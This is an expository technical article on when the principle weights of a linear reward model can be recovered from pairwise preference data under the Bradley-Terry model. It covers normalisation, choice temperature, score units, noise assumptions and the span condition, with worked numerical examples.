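# Which principle weights can be recovered from pairwise preferences: identifiability of linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model

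## The linear preference model and the meaning of identifiability

Preference data for a language model consists of choices between two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a number, and then train the language model to write responses with high rewards. People who choose between responses usually care about more than one principle, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or concision. A common way to represent this is a weighted sum of scores, one for each principle. The weights do not appear in the data, so they must be inferred from the choices. In statistics, the weights are called identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine them.

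### Where the choices come from

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a typical dataset as a list of triplets, each containing a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers draw a prompt from an existing collection, sample several responses from existing models, and ask a human labeller to rank them. If there are only two responses, the labeller just chooses one over the other.

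An AI system can replace the human labeller. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model supply every label for harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, they drew one of 16 written principles at random, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful response, and showed it to the model with the conversation and both responses. The model's probabilities for the two options, rescaled to sum to one, became the label. The final dataset combined 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness with 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. No single comparison required the labeller to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, so the reward model's trade-off between them depended partly on how the researchers mixed the two sets.

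A triplet does not include the reason for the choice. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) points out that this makes preference data hard to audit, which is especially problematic when the choices serve as a proxy for human values. In some datasets, such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators wrote a short justification for each choice. A keyword search linked 49.4% of these justifications to correctness and 31.2% to verbosity. These percentages measure how often annotators mentioned a principle. A weight would instead express a trade-off, such as how much correctness an annotator would give up for a shorter answer.

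That quantity has practical uses. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how evaluators turn ratings on separate criteria into an overall verdict. Someone who knows the rule can see what the evaluators care about and find individual verdicts that depart from common practice. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use the weights to build personalised models. They blend models that were each trained on a single reward, in proportions equal to a user's estimated weights. They estimate the weights from choices because users may find it easier to compare two outputs than to state numbers.

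### Scores, weights and choice probabilities

A principle score is a number for how well a response to a prompt satisfies one principle. AI judges can produce these scores too. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to rate each response on 13 features, including factuality and readability. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes two ways of getting a score from an AI judge. The judge can give each option a whole number from 0 to 5, which is fast, but it tends to apply the scale inconsistently from one option to the next. It can also compare options in pairs, about 30 times per option on each dimension, and a statistical model then converts the wins and losses into scores. Clifford and colleagues use a coarser measure, in which the judge only votes for one response or the other, or marks the principle as not applicable.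 Some features don't need a judge. For example, *DSArena* (2026), an evaluation of AI data-science agents, uses measurements such as the number of figures in an analysis.

For now, take the scores as known and fixed. Write s(x, y) for the list of principle scores of response y to prompt x, and w for the list of principle weights. The linear reward is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight:

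r(x, y) = w · s(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + …

When a labeller compares responses A and B, only the gap between their rewards matters. Let d be the difference vector, the scores of A minus the scores of B. The reward gap is then w · d. The Bradley-Terry model turns this gap into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(w · d / τ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero, and τ is the choice temperature. A higher temperature brings every probability closer to one half, so the choices are noisier.

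As a running example, suppose there are two principles, helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights (2, 1) and temperature 1. Response A is 1 point more helpful than response B and half a point less harmless, so d = (1, −0.5). The reward advantage of A is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the labeller chooses A with probability σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. With the same weights, this probability would be 0.68 at temperature 2 and 0.95 at temperature 0.5.

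The reward difference can also be calculated from the choice probability. If the labeller chooses A over B with probability 0.82, the odds are 0.82 to 0.18, and the natural logarithm of those odds, about 1.5, is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Each choice probability therefore gives one linear equation in the weights, and most of what follows involves counting and comparing these equations.

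*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Ernst Zermelo with introducing the formula in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry with formalising it in 1952. Zermelo gave each player a positive "playing strength" and set the probability of winning equal to the player's share of the two strengths combined. The logarithm of a strength corresponds to a reward. In the example, A has e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the strength of B, so A's probability of winning is 4.5 / 5.5, which is again 0.82. Economists who study discrete choices, such as whether a commuter takes the bus or the car, derive the same formula differently. They assume that a person picks the option with the highest utility, where utility is a fixed part plus random noise. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry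 formula, and the temperature measures the spread of the noise.

### Which weights fit the choices

The study of identification developed in economics, where the textbook example is supply and demand. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces it to Philip Wright, who recognised in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, because shifts in demand had moved the market along it. Every recorded price and quantity lies on both curves, so more records of the same kind may not be enough to tell the curves apart.

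Two vectors of principle weights are observationally equivalent if they give the same choice probability on every comparison made. A quantity that depends on the weights is identifiable if it has the same value for all observationally equivalent weight vectors. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) states the standard version for a parameter, which requires a one-to-one mapping from parameter values to distributions of data. Defining identifiability for any quantity, not just the full weight vector, is useful because the data can determine some combination of the weights without determining each one.

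Suppose the dataset contains only the comparison described above, repeated any number of times, and the temperature is known to be 1. As the repetitions increase, the observed choice frequency settles at 0.82, which gives w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 1.5, an equation that many weight vectors satisfy.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Reward advantage of A | Attitude to harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | Counts half as much per point as helpfulness |
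| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | Does not count |
| (3, 3) | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | Counts as much per point as helpfulness |
| (1, −1) | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Counts against a response |

The reward advantage of A over B is identifiable here, but the two weights and their ratio are not. The identified set consists of all the weight vectors that fit the choice probabilities equally well, and in this case it is a straight line. A quantity is point-identified when only one value is compatible with the observed distribution (Ruggieri, 2020, *The Theory of Identification*). Adding any multiple of (1, 2) to the weights moves them along the line without changing any choice probability in the data, so (1, 2) is an unidentified direction.

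Suppose a further comparison is between two equally helpful responses, one of which is a full point more harmless, so that d = (0, 1). If the labeller chooses the more harmless response with probability σ(1), or 0.73, then w₂ = 1. Combined with the earlier equation, this gives w₁ = 2, so the identified set is a single point. The new comparison helps because its difference vector points in a new direction. In general, identifying the weights requires difference vectors that span the space of weights, which *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls the usual full-rank condition. Scores that always move together violate this condition.

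The example also assumed a known temperature. If the temperature were unknown, weights of (4, 2) at temperature 2 would fit equally well. Researchers handle this kind of ambiguity with a normalisation, a convention that picks one member of a set of equivalent parameters without adding information. Shen and colleagues require the weights to sum to one, so weights of (2, 1) at temperature 1 become (2/3, 1/3) at temperature 1/3, and every choice probability stays the same.

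Some constraints that look like normalisations are assumptions. Shen and colleagues also require every weight to be zero or more, which is an assumption about the labeller and rules out the last row of the table. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero "to ensure the identifiability" of the true parameter. This would be only a convention for a list of players' strengths on the logarithmic scale, because adding the same constant to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to principle weights generally does change the probabilities. In the example, adding 1 to both weights gives (3, 2) and raises the probability of choosing A from 0.82 to 0.88. Requiring the weights to sum to zero would exclude the true weights (2, 1).

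### Unlimited data, limited data and a false model

Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data would determine the weights, which is a separate question from whether the available data does. Lewbel writes that the study of identification "logically precedes estimation", since no method can converge on a quantity that the full distribution of the data does not determine. For the single comparison with d = (1, −0.5), a standard 95% confidence interval for the reward advantage runs from about 1.0 to 2.0 with 100 labels, and from about 1.45 to 1.55 with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate of w₁ − 0.5w₂ much more precise, but they rule out none of the four rows in the table.

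A small sample can fail to give a finite estimate even when the quantity is identifiable. With ten labels there is a 13% chance that all ten favour A, in which case the best-fitting reward advantage is infinite. Fang and colleagues describe the same failure for a player who wins every game. An error bound can also hold while individual weights remain undetermined. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, but they measure that error using the difference vectors, so an error along an unidentified direction counts as zero.

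A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any choices are observed, and always returns an answer. In simulations where both the model and the prior were correct, the nominal 90% intervals of Shen and colleagues contained the true temperature-scaled weights 88.9% of the time after only 10 comparisons. The intervals were well calibrated, but the tasks had 16 to 29 rewards, and 10 difference vectors cannot span 16 dimensions, so part of each answer came from the prior.

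Neither kind of result establishes that the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward is true, and the fitting procedure returns weights whether or not it is. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the choices do not follow the model, fitting it with ample data yields the closest approximation to them, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. A different selection of comparisons can therefore produce different weights for the same labeller, as Shen and colleagues note of their own method.

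The assumptions are partly testable if the dataset has more kinds of comparison than weights. Weights of (2, 1) imply that a response 1 point more helpful and equally harmless wins with probability 0.88. If labellers choose it only 70% of the time, no pair of weights fits all three comparisons, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

Relaxing the assumptions to make the model more realistic can also make identifiable weights unidentifiable. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labellers who attend only partly to the reward gap and lean towards one option by default. In that model, the log-odds of 1.5 could come from a reward advantage of 3 at half attention, or from a default leaning of 1.5 with no reward advantage. If the attention levels and defaults are unrestricted, every reward function fits the data.

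### What a weight measures

In a linear preference model, the weights set the rate at which one principle trades against another. With weights of (2, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for the loss of two points of harmlessness. The word "weight" suggests moral importance instead. Kitch and Shah observe that users of linear models take the criterion with the largest coefficient to matter most in the decision. Go and colleagues describe a coefficient as a feature's importance, but specify that they mean importance for predicting human judgements.

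Such a rate depends on the units. If the judge rated harmlessness on a scale twice as long, every harmlessness score would double, the coefficient would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the labeller's choices would stay the same. Go and colleagues standardise their scores to a variance of 1 in the training data. This makes the units comparable in one sense, but the coefficients then depend on the collection of responses. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 and harmlessness scores a standard deviation of 3. Standardising turns the weights (2, 1) into (2, 3), and harmlessness now appears to matter more. In a collection of mostly innocuous responses, where harmlessness has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same labeller would get weights of (2, 0.2).

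A linear fit can also reverse the true order of importance of two criteria, which Kitch and Shah prove can happen if evaluators' preferences are more complex than a weighted sum and the sample is unbalanced. A coefficient can be far from a person's values. For example, a labeller might reject any response below a certain level of harmlessness, whatever its other merits, and judge the rest only on helpfulness. If every response in the dataset clears the threshold, the fitted weight on harmlessness will be zero.

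## Additive shifts and overall scale

In the running example, one more comparison determined weights that a single comparison had left open. Other ambiguities remain after any number of comparisons because they come from the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula uses the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to both has no effect. It also divides that difference by the choice temperature, so multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number has no effect either.

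### Constants that cancel

If responses A and B to the same prompt have rewards of 3 and 1.5, a labeller at temperature 1 chooses A with probability σ(1.5), or 0.82. Rewards of 103 and 101.5 give the same probability. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) state that two reward functions have the same likelihood on every dataset if they differ only by a prompt-only shift, an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the response. Such shifts cause problems for methods that use the level of the reward. For example, some methods encourage exploration by giving a bonus to reward functions under which the best policy would get a high reward. Adding 100 to every reward would increase the bonus without improving the fit. Chen and colleagues avoid this by measuring reward relative to its average under a fixed policy, so that the constant also cancels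 in the bonus.

Suppose each response has its own free score, and a graph has a dot for each response and a line between any two that a labeller compared. The scores have one undetermined additive constant for each connected part of the graph. If labellers compared only A with B and C with D, the graph has two parts. The data determine the gap within each pair, but adding the same number to the scores of C and D doesn't change the probabilities for either pair, so the data can't determine whether B is better than C. Comparing B with C would join the parts and leave one constant for all four responses.

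If the graph is connected, a normalisation can fix the remaining constant. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, compare the two usual choices: setting one object's score to zero, or making all the scores sum to zero. Other linear constraints also work if adding a constant to every score would violate them. Setting the scores of A and B equal does not work, because they stay equal when both rise by the same amount. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero constraint minimises the total variance of the estimated scores, whereas a badly chosen reference object can add its uncertainty to the other scores. Both constraints give the same estimated gaps between scores and the same uncertainty about those gaps.

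Preference datasets for language models are far from connected, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) notes that these datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. With 10,000 such prompts, 20,000 scores would be free and only 10,000 gaps observed. A linear reward avoids this problem because the same weights apply to every prompt. In the running example, the difference vectors (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) determine both weights even if they come from unrelated prompts.

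This advantage depends on the assumption that the principle scores account for the whole reward. Fang and colleagues discuss models in which each object has a free merit in addition to its measured characteristics, and point out that the free merits can absorb any characteristic whose value for each object stays the same across comparisons. In a dataset of responses, raising the weight on helpfulness by 1 and lowering each response's free merit by its helpfulness score would leave every reward unchanged. Without restrictions on the free merits, the data would determine none of the weights.

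### Scores that never differ within a comparison

Suppose one of the scores in a linear reward measures how sensitive the topic of the prompt is. Two responses to the same prompt get the same score, so this entry is zero in every difference vector. A weight of 5 on topic sensitivity then gives the same choice probabilities as a weight of −5.

The same thing happens when economists study how a traveller's age affects the choice between car and bus. Age is the same for both options, so economists can't estimate both its effect on the utility of the car and its effect on the utility of the bus, as SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains. If they set the effect for the car to zero, the coefficient for the bus measures how age changes the utility of the bus relative to the car.

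Topic sensitivity can likewise affect choices by changing how much another principle counts. Suppose the weight on harmlessness is 1 for ordinary topics, which have a sensitivity of 0, and 1 + θ for sensitive topics, which have a sensitivity of 1. The reward now includes the product of sensitivity and harmlessness, which can differ between two responses. If labellers compare two equally helpful responses, one of them a point more harmless, and choose the more harmless one 73% of the time on ordinary topics and 88% of the time on sensitive ones, the log-odds are about 1 and 2, so θ is about 1. Any effect that sensitivity has equally on both responses' rewards still can't be determined.

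Some scores could differ within a comparison but happen not to. If no response in a dataset cites a source, the weight on citing sources can't be recovered, just like the weight on topic sensitivity. Adding responses that cite sources would make it recoverable. New responses to the same prompts would not do the same for the weight on topic sensitivity, which would require labellers to compare responses to different prompts. Zhu and colleagues mention that their results extend to such comparisons, although it is not obvious how a labeller should compare an answer about tax with an answer about medication.

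### Scores with a fixed total

A weight can also be undetermined when every score varies. Suppose a judge describes each response by dividing ten points among helpfulness, harmlessness and concision. Response A gets (5, 3, 2) and response B gets (4, 4, 2), so the difference vector is (1, −1, 0). With weights of (2, 1, 0), the rewards are 13 and 12. Adding 1 to every weight gives (3, 2, 1) and rewards of 23 and 22. Both rewards rise by ten because the scores always sum to ten, so the gap between them stays the same. The all-ones vector, (1, 1, 1), is therefore an unidentified direction.

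The weights (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) all give the same preference probabilities, but concision doesn't count under the first, counts in favour of a response under the second, and counts against it under the third. The ratio of the first two weights also changes. If the temperature is known, the differences between weights are identifiable, so we can infer from the data that moving a point from harmlessness to helpfulness adds 1 to the reward. We can't infer how much a point of helpfulness adds by itself, because no response in this system can gain a point without losing one elsewhere.

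If the temperature is also unknown, requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1 is not enough to identify the weights. Weights of (2/3, 1/3, 0) at temperature 1/3 give the same choice probabilities as weights of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) at temperature 1/6, and both satisfy the constraint. Shen and colleagues use this constraint and show that it identifies the weights and the temperature if the difference vectors span the whole space of weights. Here they cannot span it, because the entries of every difference vector sum to zero.

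Requiring the weights to sum to zero works for these scores because it selects (1, 0, −1) from the three vectors above. Zhu and colleagues impose this constraint on linear rewards in general, where the scores need not have a fixed total. For a language model, the scores are usually numbers taken from the model's last internal layer. The constraint is merely a normalisation when every weight vector that violates it can be replaced by one that satisfies it without changing any choice probability. This requires an unidentified direction whose entries do not sum to zero. The standard example is the all-ones vector, which is unidentified when the scores have a fixed total. They do if each response has its own score that equals 1 for that response and 0 for every other, and the weights are then the free scores described earlier.

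If the difference vectors span the space of weights, there is no such direction, and the constraint rules out true weights such as (2, 1). Suppose these are the true weights and a dataset contains equal numbers of the comparisons (1, −0.5) and (0, 1). With unlimited data, the best-fitting weights that sum to zero are about (0.31, −0.31), so the weight on harmlessness has the wrong sign. Under these weights, the predicted probability that labellers choose A over B is 61%, when the true figure is 82%. The predicted probability that they choose the more harmless of two equally helpful responses is 42%, when the true figure is 73%.

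With only the first comparison, the unidentified direction (1, 2) has entries that sum to 3, so the constraint does not worsen the fit. It selects (1, −1), which reproduces the 82% exactly but again gives harmlessness a negative weight. A normalisation can therefore leave predictions unchanged and still produce weights that nobody should interpret. Zhu and colleagues do not seem to need the constraint for their error bound, because the bound ignores unidentified directions.

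### Weights and temperature

Weights of (4, 2) at temperature 2 fit the running example as well as (2, 1) at temperature 1 because the choices depend only on the ratio w/τ. Researchers usually set the temperature to 1, so the fitted "weights" are weights divided by temperature. Requiring non-negative weights to sum to 1 also fixes the scale, but this is not always possible if negative weights are allowed. For example, no multiple of (1, −1) sums to 1.

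Either convention is harmless by itself, but using both restricts the model. Shen and colleagues rescale their difference vectors so that no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. Their weights also sum to 1, so the reward gap can never exceed 1. They point out that also setting the temperature to 1 would confine every choice probability to between 0.27 and 0.73. The model could not then represent a user who chooses one response 95% of the time, so they estimate the temperature instead.

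The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit* warn that a scale parameter can exist even if it is not identifiable. People differ in how consistently they choose, and this affects their fitted weights. The table below shows the helpfulness and harmlessness weights of three hypothetical annotators.

| Annotator | Weights | Temperature | Fitted weights, with temperature set to 1 | Ratio of weights |
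|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 0.5) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (2, 2) | 1 |

Annotator 2 has the same weights as annotator 1 but makes noisier choices, so both fitted weights are half as large. Annotator 3 cares half as much about helpfulness as annotator 1 but chooses more consistently, so their fitted helpfulness weights are equal. Choices alone could not reveal these differences, since annotator 2 has the same choice probabilities as someone with weights of (1, 0.5) and a temperature of 1. The ratios in the last column don't depend on temperature. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025) cautions that each dataset also has its own scale, so fitted coefficients are not comparable across studies.

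Some economists think much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is of this kind, with all of a person's weights moving up or down together. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues (2010) developed a model in which both noise and tastes can differ between people, and tested it on 10 datasets alongside models in which only one can. Separating the two requires assumptions. Davis, Burton and Kragt explain that if two groups have the same weights, researchers can use a model in which only the noise differs between them. In the table, the fitted weights of annotators 1 and 2 are consistent with this assumption because they are proportional, but those of annotators 1 and 3 are not. Davis and colleagues also cite Hess and Rose (2012), who warn that identification may still be a problem in a model that allows both noise and weights to vary.

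The Bradley-Terry model can also be false for data combined from annotators with different noise. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 each supply half the labels. For a reward gap of 1.5, the average of their choice probabilities is 0.75, with log-odds of 1.09. For a gap of 6, the average is 0.975, with log-odds of 3.67. The second gap is four times the first, but the log-odds are only about 3.4 times as large, so no single temperature fits both comparisons.

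### Units and standardisation

The ratio of two weights does not depend on the temperature, but it does depend on the units of the scores. Doubling every harmlessness score halves the weight on harmlessness, which doubles the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the harmlessness weight. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score has no effect, because the constant cancels from the difference vector, so it does not matter whether a scale runs from 0 to 5 or from 1 to 6.

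Some comparisons do not depend on units. A principle's contribution to a choice is its weight times the score difference, and a change of units multiplies one and divides the other by the same factor, so the contribution stays the same. Comparisons between annotators who use the same scores do not depend on units either. For example, the ratio of helpfulness weight to harmlessness weight is twice as high for annotator 1 as for annotator 3, and it would still be twice as high if the harmlessness scale were twice as long.

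Standardising the scores is a change of units if it treats every comparison the same way. Shen and colleagues subtract each score's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which the weights can compensate for. They then divide each difference vector by its largest absolute entry, which varies between comparisons. The vectors (1, −0.5) and (0.2, −0.1) both become (1, −0.5), so the model assigns them the same choice probability. Without this division, a linear model with weights (2, 1) would give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.57. The division assumes that the choice temperature is proportional to the largest absolute score difference in each comparison, so that labellers are as decisive about small differences as about large ones.

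Stretching a scale unevenly also does more than change its units. If labellers care more about the step from 0 to 1 on a harmlessness scale than about the step from 4 to 5, no single weight on the original score can describe their choices.

### What noise reveals about the size of a difference

Noise in a labeller's choices can help to measure how strong a preference is. A labeller who never makes an error chooses the better response every time, whether its reward advantage is 1.5 or 0.01. A labeller whose choices are pure noise picks each response half the time. Between these extremes, how often the labeller chooses a response indicates how much better it is than the other.

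Without noise, each comparison gives an inequality instead of an equation. If an error-free labeller chooses A over B in the running example, then w₁ − 0.5w₂ > 0. If the same labeller chooses the more harmless of two equally helpful responses, then w₂ > 0. These inequalities imply only that a point of helpfulness is worth more than half a point of harmlessness, whereas the same two comparisons gave a ratio of exactly 2 when the choices were noisy. The weights that satisfy the inequalities form a cone, so every positive multiple of a solution is also a solution.

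Further comparisons can narrow the cone. An error-free labeller with weights of (2, 1) would give up 1.5 points of harmlessness for one point of helpfulness, but not 2.5, which puts the ratio of the weights between 1.5 and 2.5. With enough comparisons close to the point of indifference, the cone would shrink to a single ray, so noiseless choices can also determine the ratio. This takes many well-placed comparisons, whereas noisy choices can do it with two comparisons that are each labelled many times.

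*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which studies tasks with several steps, also observes that structured noise provides information about rewards. It quotes a concern from another 2022 paper that identifiability results may depend on "the precise structure of the decision noise revealing cardinal information", meaning information about the size of a difference. In that case, the results could fail if real choices had a different kind of noise.

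### Perfectly consistent choices

Choices without errors also cause a problem for estimation. The usual method, maximum likelihood, selects the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the dataset contains one choice of A over B, with d = (1, −0.5), and one choice of the more harmless response, with d = (0, 1). Weights of (2, 1) give these two choices a joint probability of 0.60. Weights of (4, 2) raise it to 0.84, and weights of (20, 10) raise it above 0.9999. Scaling up these weights always raises the probability, so no finite weights maximize it.

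The same thing happens whenever the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector gives the chosen response the higher reward in every comparison. Scaling up this weight vector pushes the probability of every observed choice towards 1.

A contradictory choice does not always prevent infinite estimates. Suppose the labeller also chooses the less harmless response in another comparison between equally helpful responses, so that the two choices about harmlessness cancel out. The best-fitting weight on harmlessness is now zero, but no choice contradicts a large weight on helpfulness, so that weight still goes to infinity. For the estimates to be finite, any change in the weights that makes one observed choice more likely must make another less likely. Fang and colleagues give the corresponding condition for free scores, published by Ford in 1957, which is that for every division of the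 objects into two groups, at least one member of each group must have beaten a member of the other.

Separable data is especially likely when there are many principles and few comparisons. If the difference vectors are linearly independent and the weights can be negative, some set of weights gives every chosen response a reward advantage of exactly 1. Ten such comparisons with 16 principles are therefore separable even if the labeller chose at random.

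Researchers can obtain finite estimates by penalising large weights, limiting their size or using a prior, but the size of the estimates then depends partly on that choice. Suppose a labeller chooses the more harmless response in all ten comparisons with d = (0, 1). Subtracting half the squared weight from the log-likelihood gives an estimate of about 1.6, and a penalty one tenth as large gives about 3.4. The labels support a positive weight on harmlessness in both cases, but the penalty largely determines its size.

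### How much depends on the logistic curve

The logistic function converts a choice probability of 0.82 into a reward gap of 1.5. Another curve would give a different gap. If the noise followed a normal distribution, the two probabilities in the running example, 0.82 and 0.73, would imply a weight ratio of 1.97 instead of 2. The curves differ more for lopsided choices. A choice probability of 0.9975 implies a gap six times as large as a probability of 0.73 does under the logistic curve, but only about 4.6 times as large under the normal curve.

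Most of the information about ratios depends on the same curve applying to different comparisons, but not on which curve it is. The table shows what choice probabilities determine under progressively weaker assumptions when the difference vectors are sufficiently varied.

| Assumption about the noise | What the choices determine |
|---|---|
| Logistic, with a known temperature | All the weights |
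| Logistic, with one unknown temperature | Ratios of weights |
| An unknown increasing curve, the same for every comparison | Ratios of weights |
| Logistic, with an unknown temperature for each prompt | Ratios of weights if enough prompts have several comparisons, otherwise only inequalities |
| Logistic, with an unknown temperature for each comparison | Only inequalities |
| Any noise, which can differ between comparisons | Nothing |

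The ratio of two weights can be recovered even if the curve that maps reward gaps to choice probabilities is unknown. Suppose that 88% of the time, all else equal, labellers choose a response that is one point more helpful, and that they choose one that is two points more harmless equally often. If the same increasing curve applies to both comparisons, equal probabilities imply equal reward gaps, so w₁ = 2w₂.

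*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves a related result for rewards that need not be linear. If A is better than B by u, and B is better than C by v, then A is better than C by u + v. Multiplying every gap by the same number preserves this addition, but stretching the gaps unevenly to fit a different curve from gaps to choice probabilities would break it. The choices therefore determine the reward up to its scale and a prompt-only shift. The result requires a rich set of prompts for which labellers compared all three pairs among three responses. A dataset with one comparison per prompt does not meet this condition, so recovering the reward from it needs an assumption, such as linearity, that connects different prompts.

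A common temperature may be unrealistic, since some prompts are less clear than others. Khorasani and colleagues show that if each prompt has its own temperature, multiplying a prompt's rewards and temperature by the same number changes no probability. Two comparisons for the same prompt can still reveal a ratio of weights in a linear model. If the log-odds are 0.75 for d = (1, −0.5) and 0.5 for d = (0, 1), the first reward gap must be 1.5 times the second, which gives w₁ = 2w₂ at any temperature. With only one comparison per prompt, the unknown temperature could explain log-odds of any size, so only their sign is informative.

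The noise may differ between comparisons for the same prompt. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, labellers may split evenly because two responses are almost equally good, or because an important difference between them is hard to notice. If labellers are equally inattentive in every comparison, the only effect is a higher temperature. If their attention varies, the choices show at most which response in each pair is better, and a fitted Bradley-Terry model can get even that wrong. In one of the paper's examples, response A is better than B, and B is better than C. Labellers choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right in every pair, but the fitted model ranks B above A because of B's large majority over C.

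*Time will tell* (2018) notes the well-known but rarely stated fact that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. For example, suppose the reward of A is 0.5 lower than the reward of B. Noise adds 1 to the advantage of A in 82% of comparisons and subtracts about 4.6 in the rest, so it averages out to zero. The labeller then chooses A 82% of the time even though B has the higher reward. The paper also cites Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who analysed one dataset of risky choices under two assumptions about noise. When they assumed constant noise, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk. When they allowed the noise to vary, the alternatives fitted no better than the standard model.

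## Collinear principle scores

Collinear principle scores can leave the weights undetermined even when the noise is logistic with a temperature of 1, so that each choice probability gives an exact reward gap. Scores are collinear when some fixed weighted sum of the score differences is zero in every comparison. For example, in a dataset of answers to risky questions, the more helpful answer might always be less harmless by a proportional amount, so labellers would never see the two principles vary separately.

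### The span condition

Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. With the temperature fixed, two weight vectors w and v give the same choice probabilities exactly when their difference is orthogonal to every difference vector in the data:

σ(w · d) = σ(v · d) for every d, if and only if (w − v) · d = 0 for every d

The logistic function is strictly increasing, so w and v give the same preference probability exactly when they give the same reward gap. This means w · d = v · d, which is the condition on the right.

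The span of the difference vectors is the set of vectors that result from multiplying each of them by some number and adding the results. The weights are identifiable if and only if this span is the whole space of weights. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, prove this for a broader model, in which labellers may use only the features that stand out in a particular pair. The proof has two halves:

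- Suppose the difference vectors span the whole space, and w and v fit equally well. Then w − v is a combination of difference vectors. It is orthogonal to each of them, so it is orthogonal to any combination of them, including itself. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to itself, so w = v.
- Suppose they do not span the whole space. Then some nonzero vector n is orthogonal to all of them. Adding n to the weights changes no choice probability, so the data cannot distinguish w from w + n.

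A combination of weights c · w is identifiable if and only if c lies in the span of the difference vectors. With two weights, for example, c = (1, 0) gives the first weight and c = (1, 1) gives their sum. If c = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a difference vector, then c · w = a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + …, and the data determine every reward gap w · dᵢ. If c lies outside the span, it has a nonzero component n orthogonal to every difference vector. Adding n to w changes c · w by the squared length of n but changes no choice probability.

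This condition depends only on the scores, so researchers can check it before collecting any labels. They can write the difference vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. With k weights and rank r, k − r independent directions are unidentified. If the temperature is unknown, only the ratios of the combinations in the span are identifiable.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, use the same idea for language models trained directly on comparisons. They replace the difference vector with one that measures how much the predicted reward gap changes with each parameter. They point out that if the candidate responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, some directions remain unknown "no matter how many comparisons we collect". Their analysis assumes that the possible parameters differ from the true ones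 only within the span of these vectors. This is harmless if the goal is a policy that chooses among the candidate responses, because the other directions do not affect that choice, but it would assume part of the answer if the goal were to recover the weights.

### When every comparison has the same direction

Suppose the true weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are (2, 1), and the harmlessness difference in every pair is minus half the helpfulness difference. The table compares these weights with (3, 3).

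| Difference vector | Reward gap with weights (2, 1) | Reward gap with weights (3, 3) | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.25) | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 | 0.68 |
| (1, −0.5) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| (2, −1) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0.95 |

The three equations are all multiples of w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 1.5, so they have the same line of solutions as the single repeated comparison earlier. Comparisons of different sizes help test the model, since the three probabilities might not have fitted any point on the line, but even a perfect fit would not show which point is correct. Even the sum of the weights is not identifiable, because (1, 1) is not a multiple of (1, −0.5).

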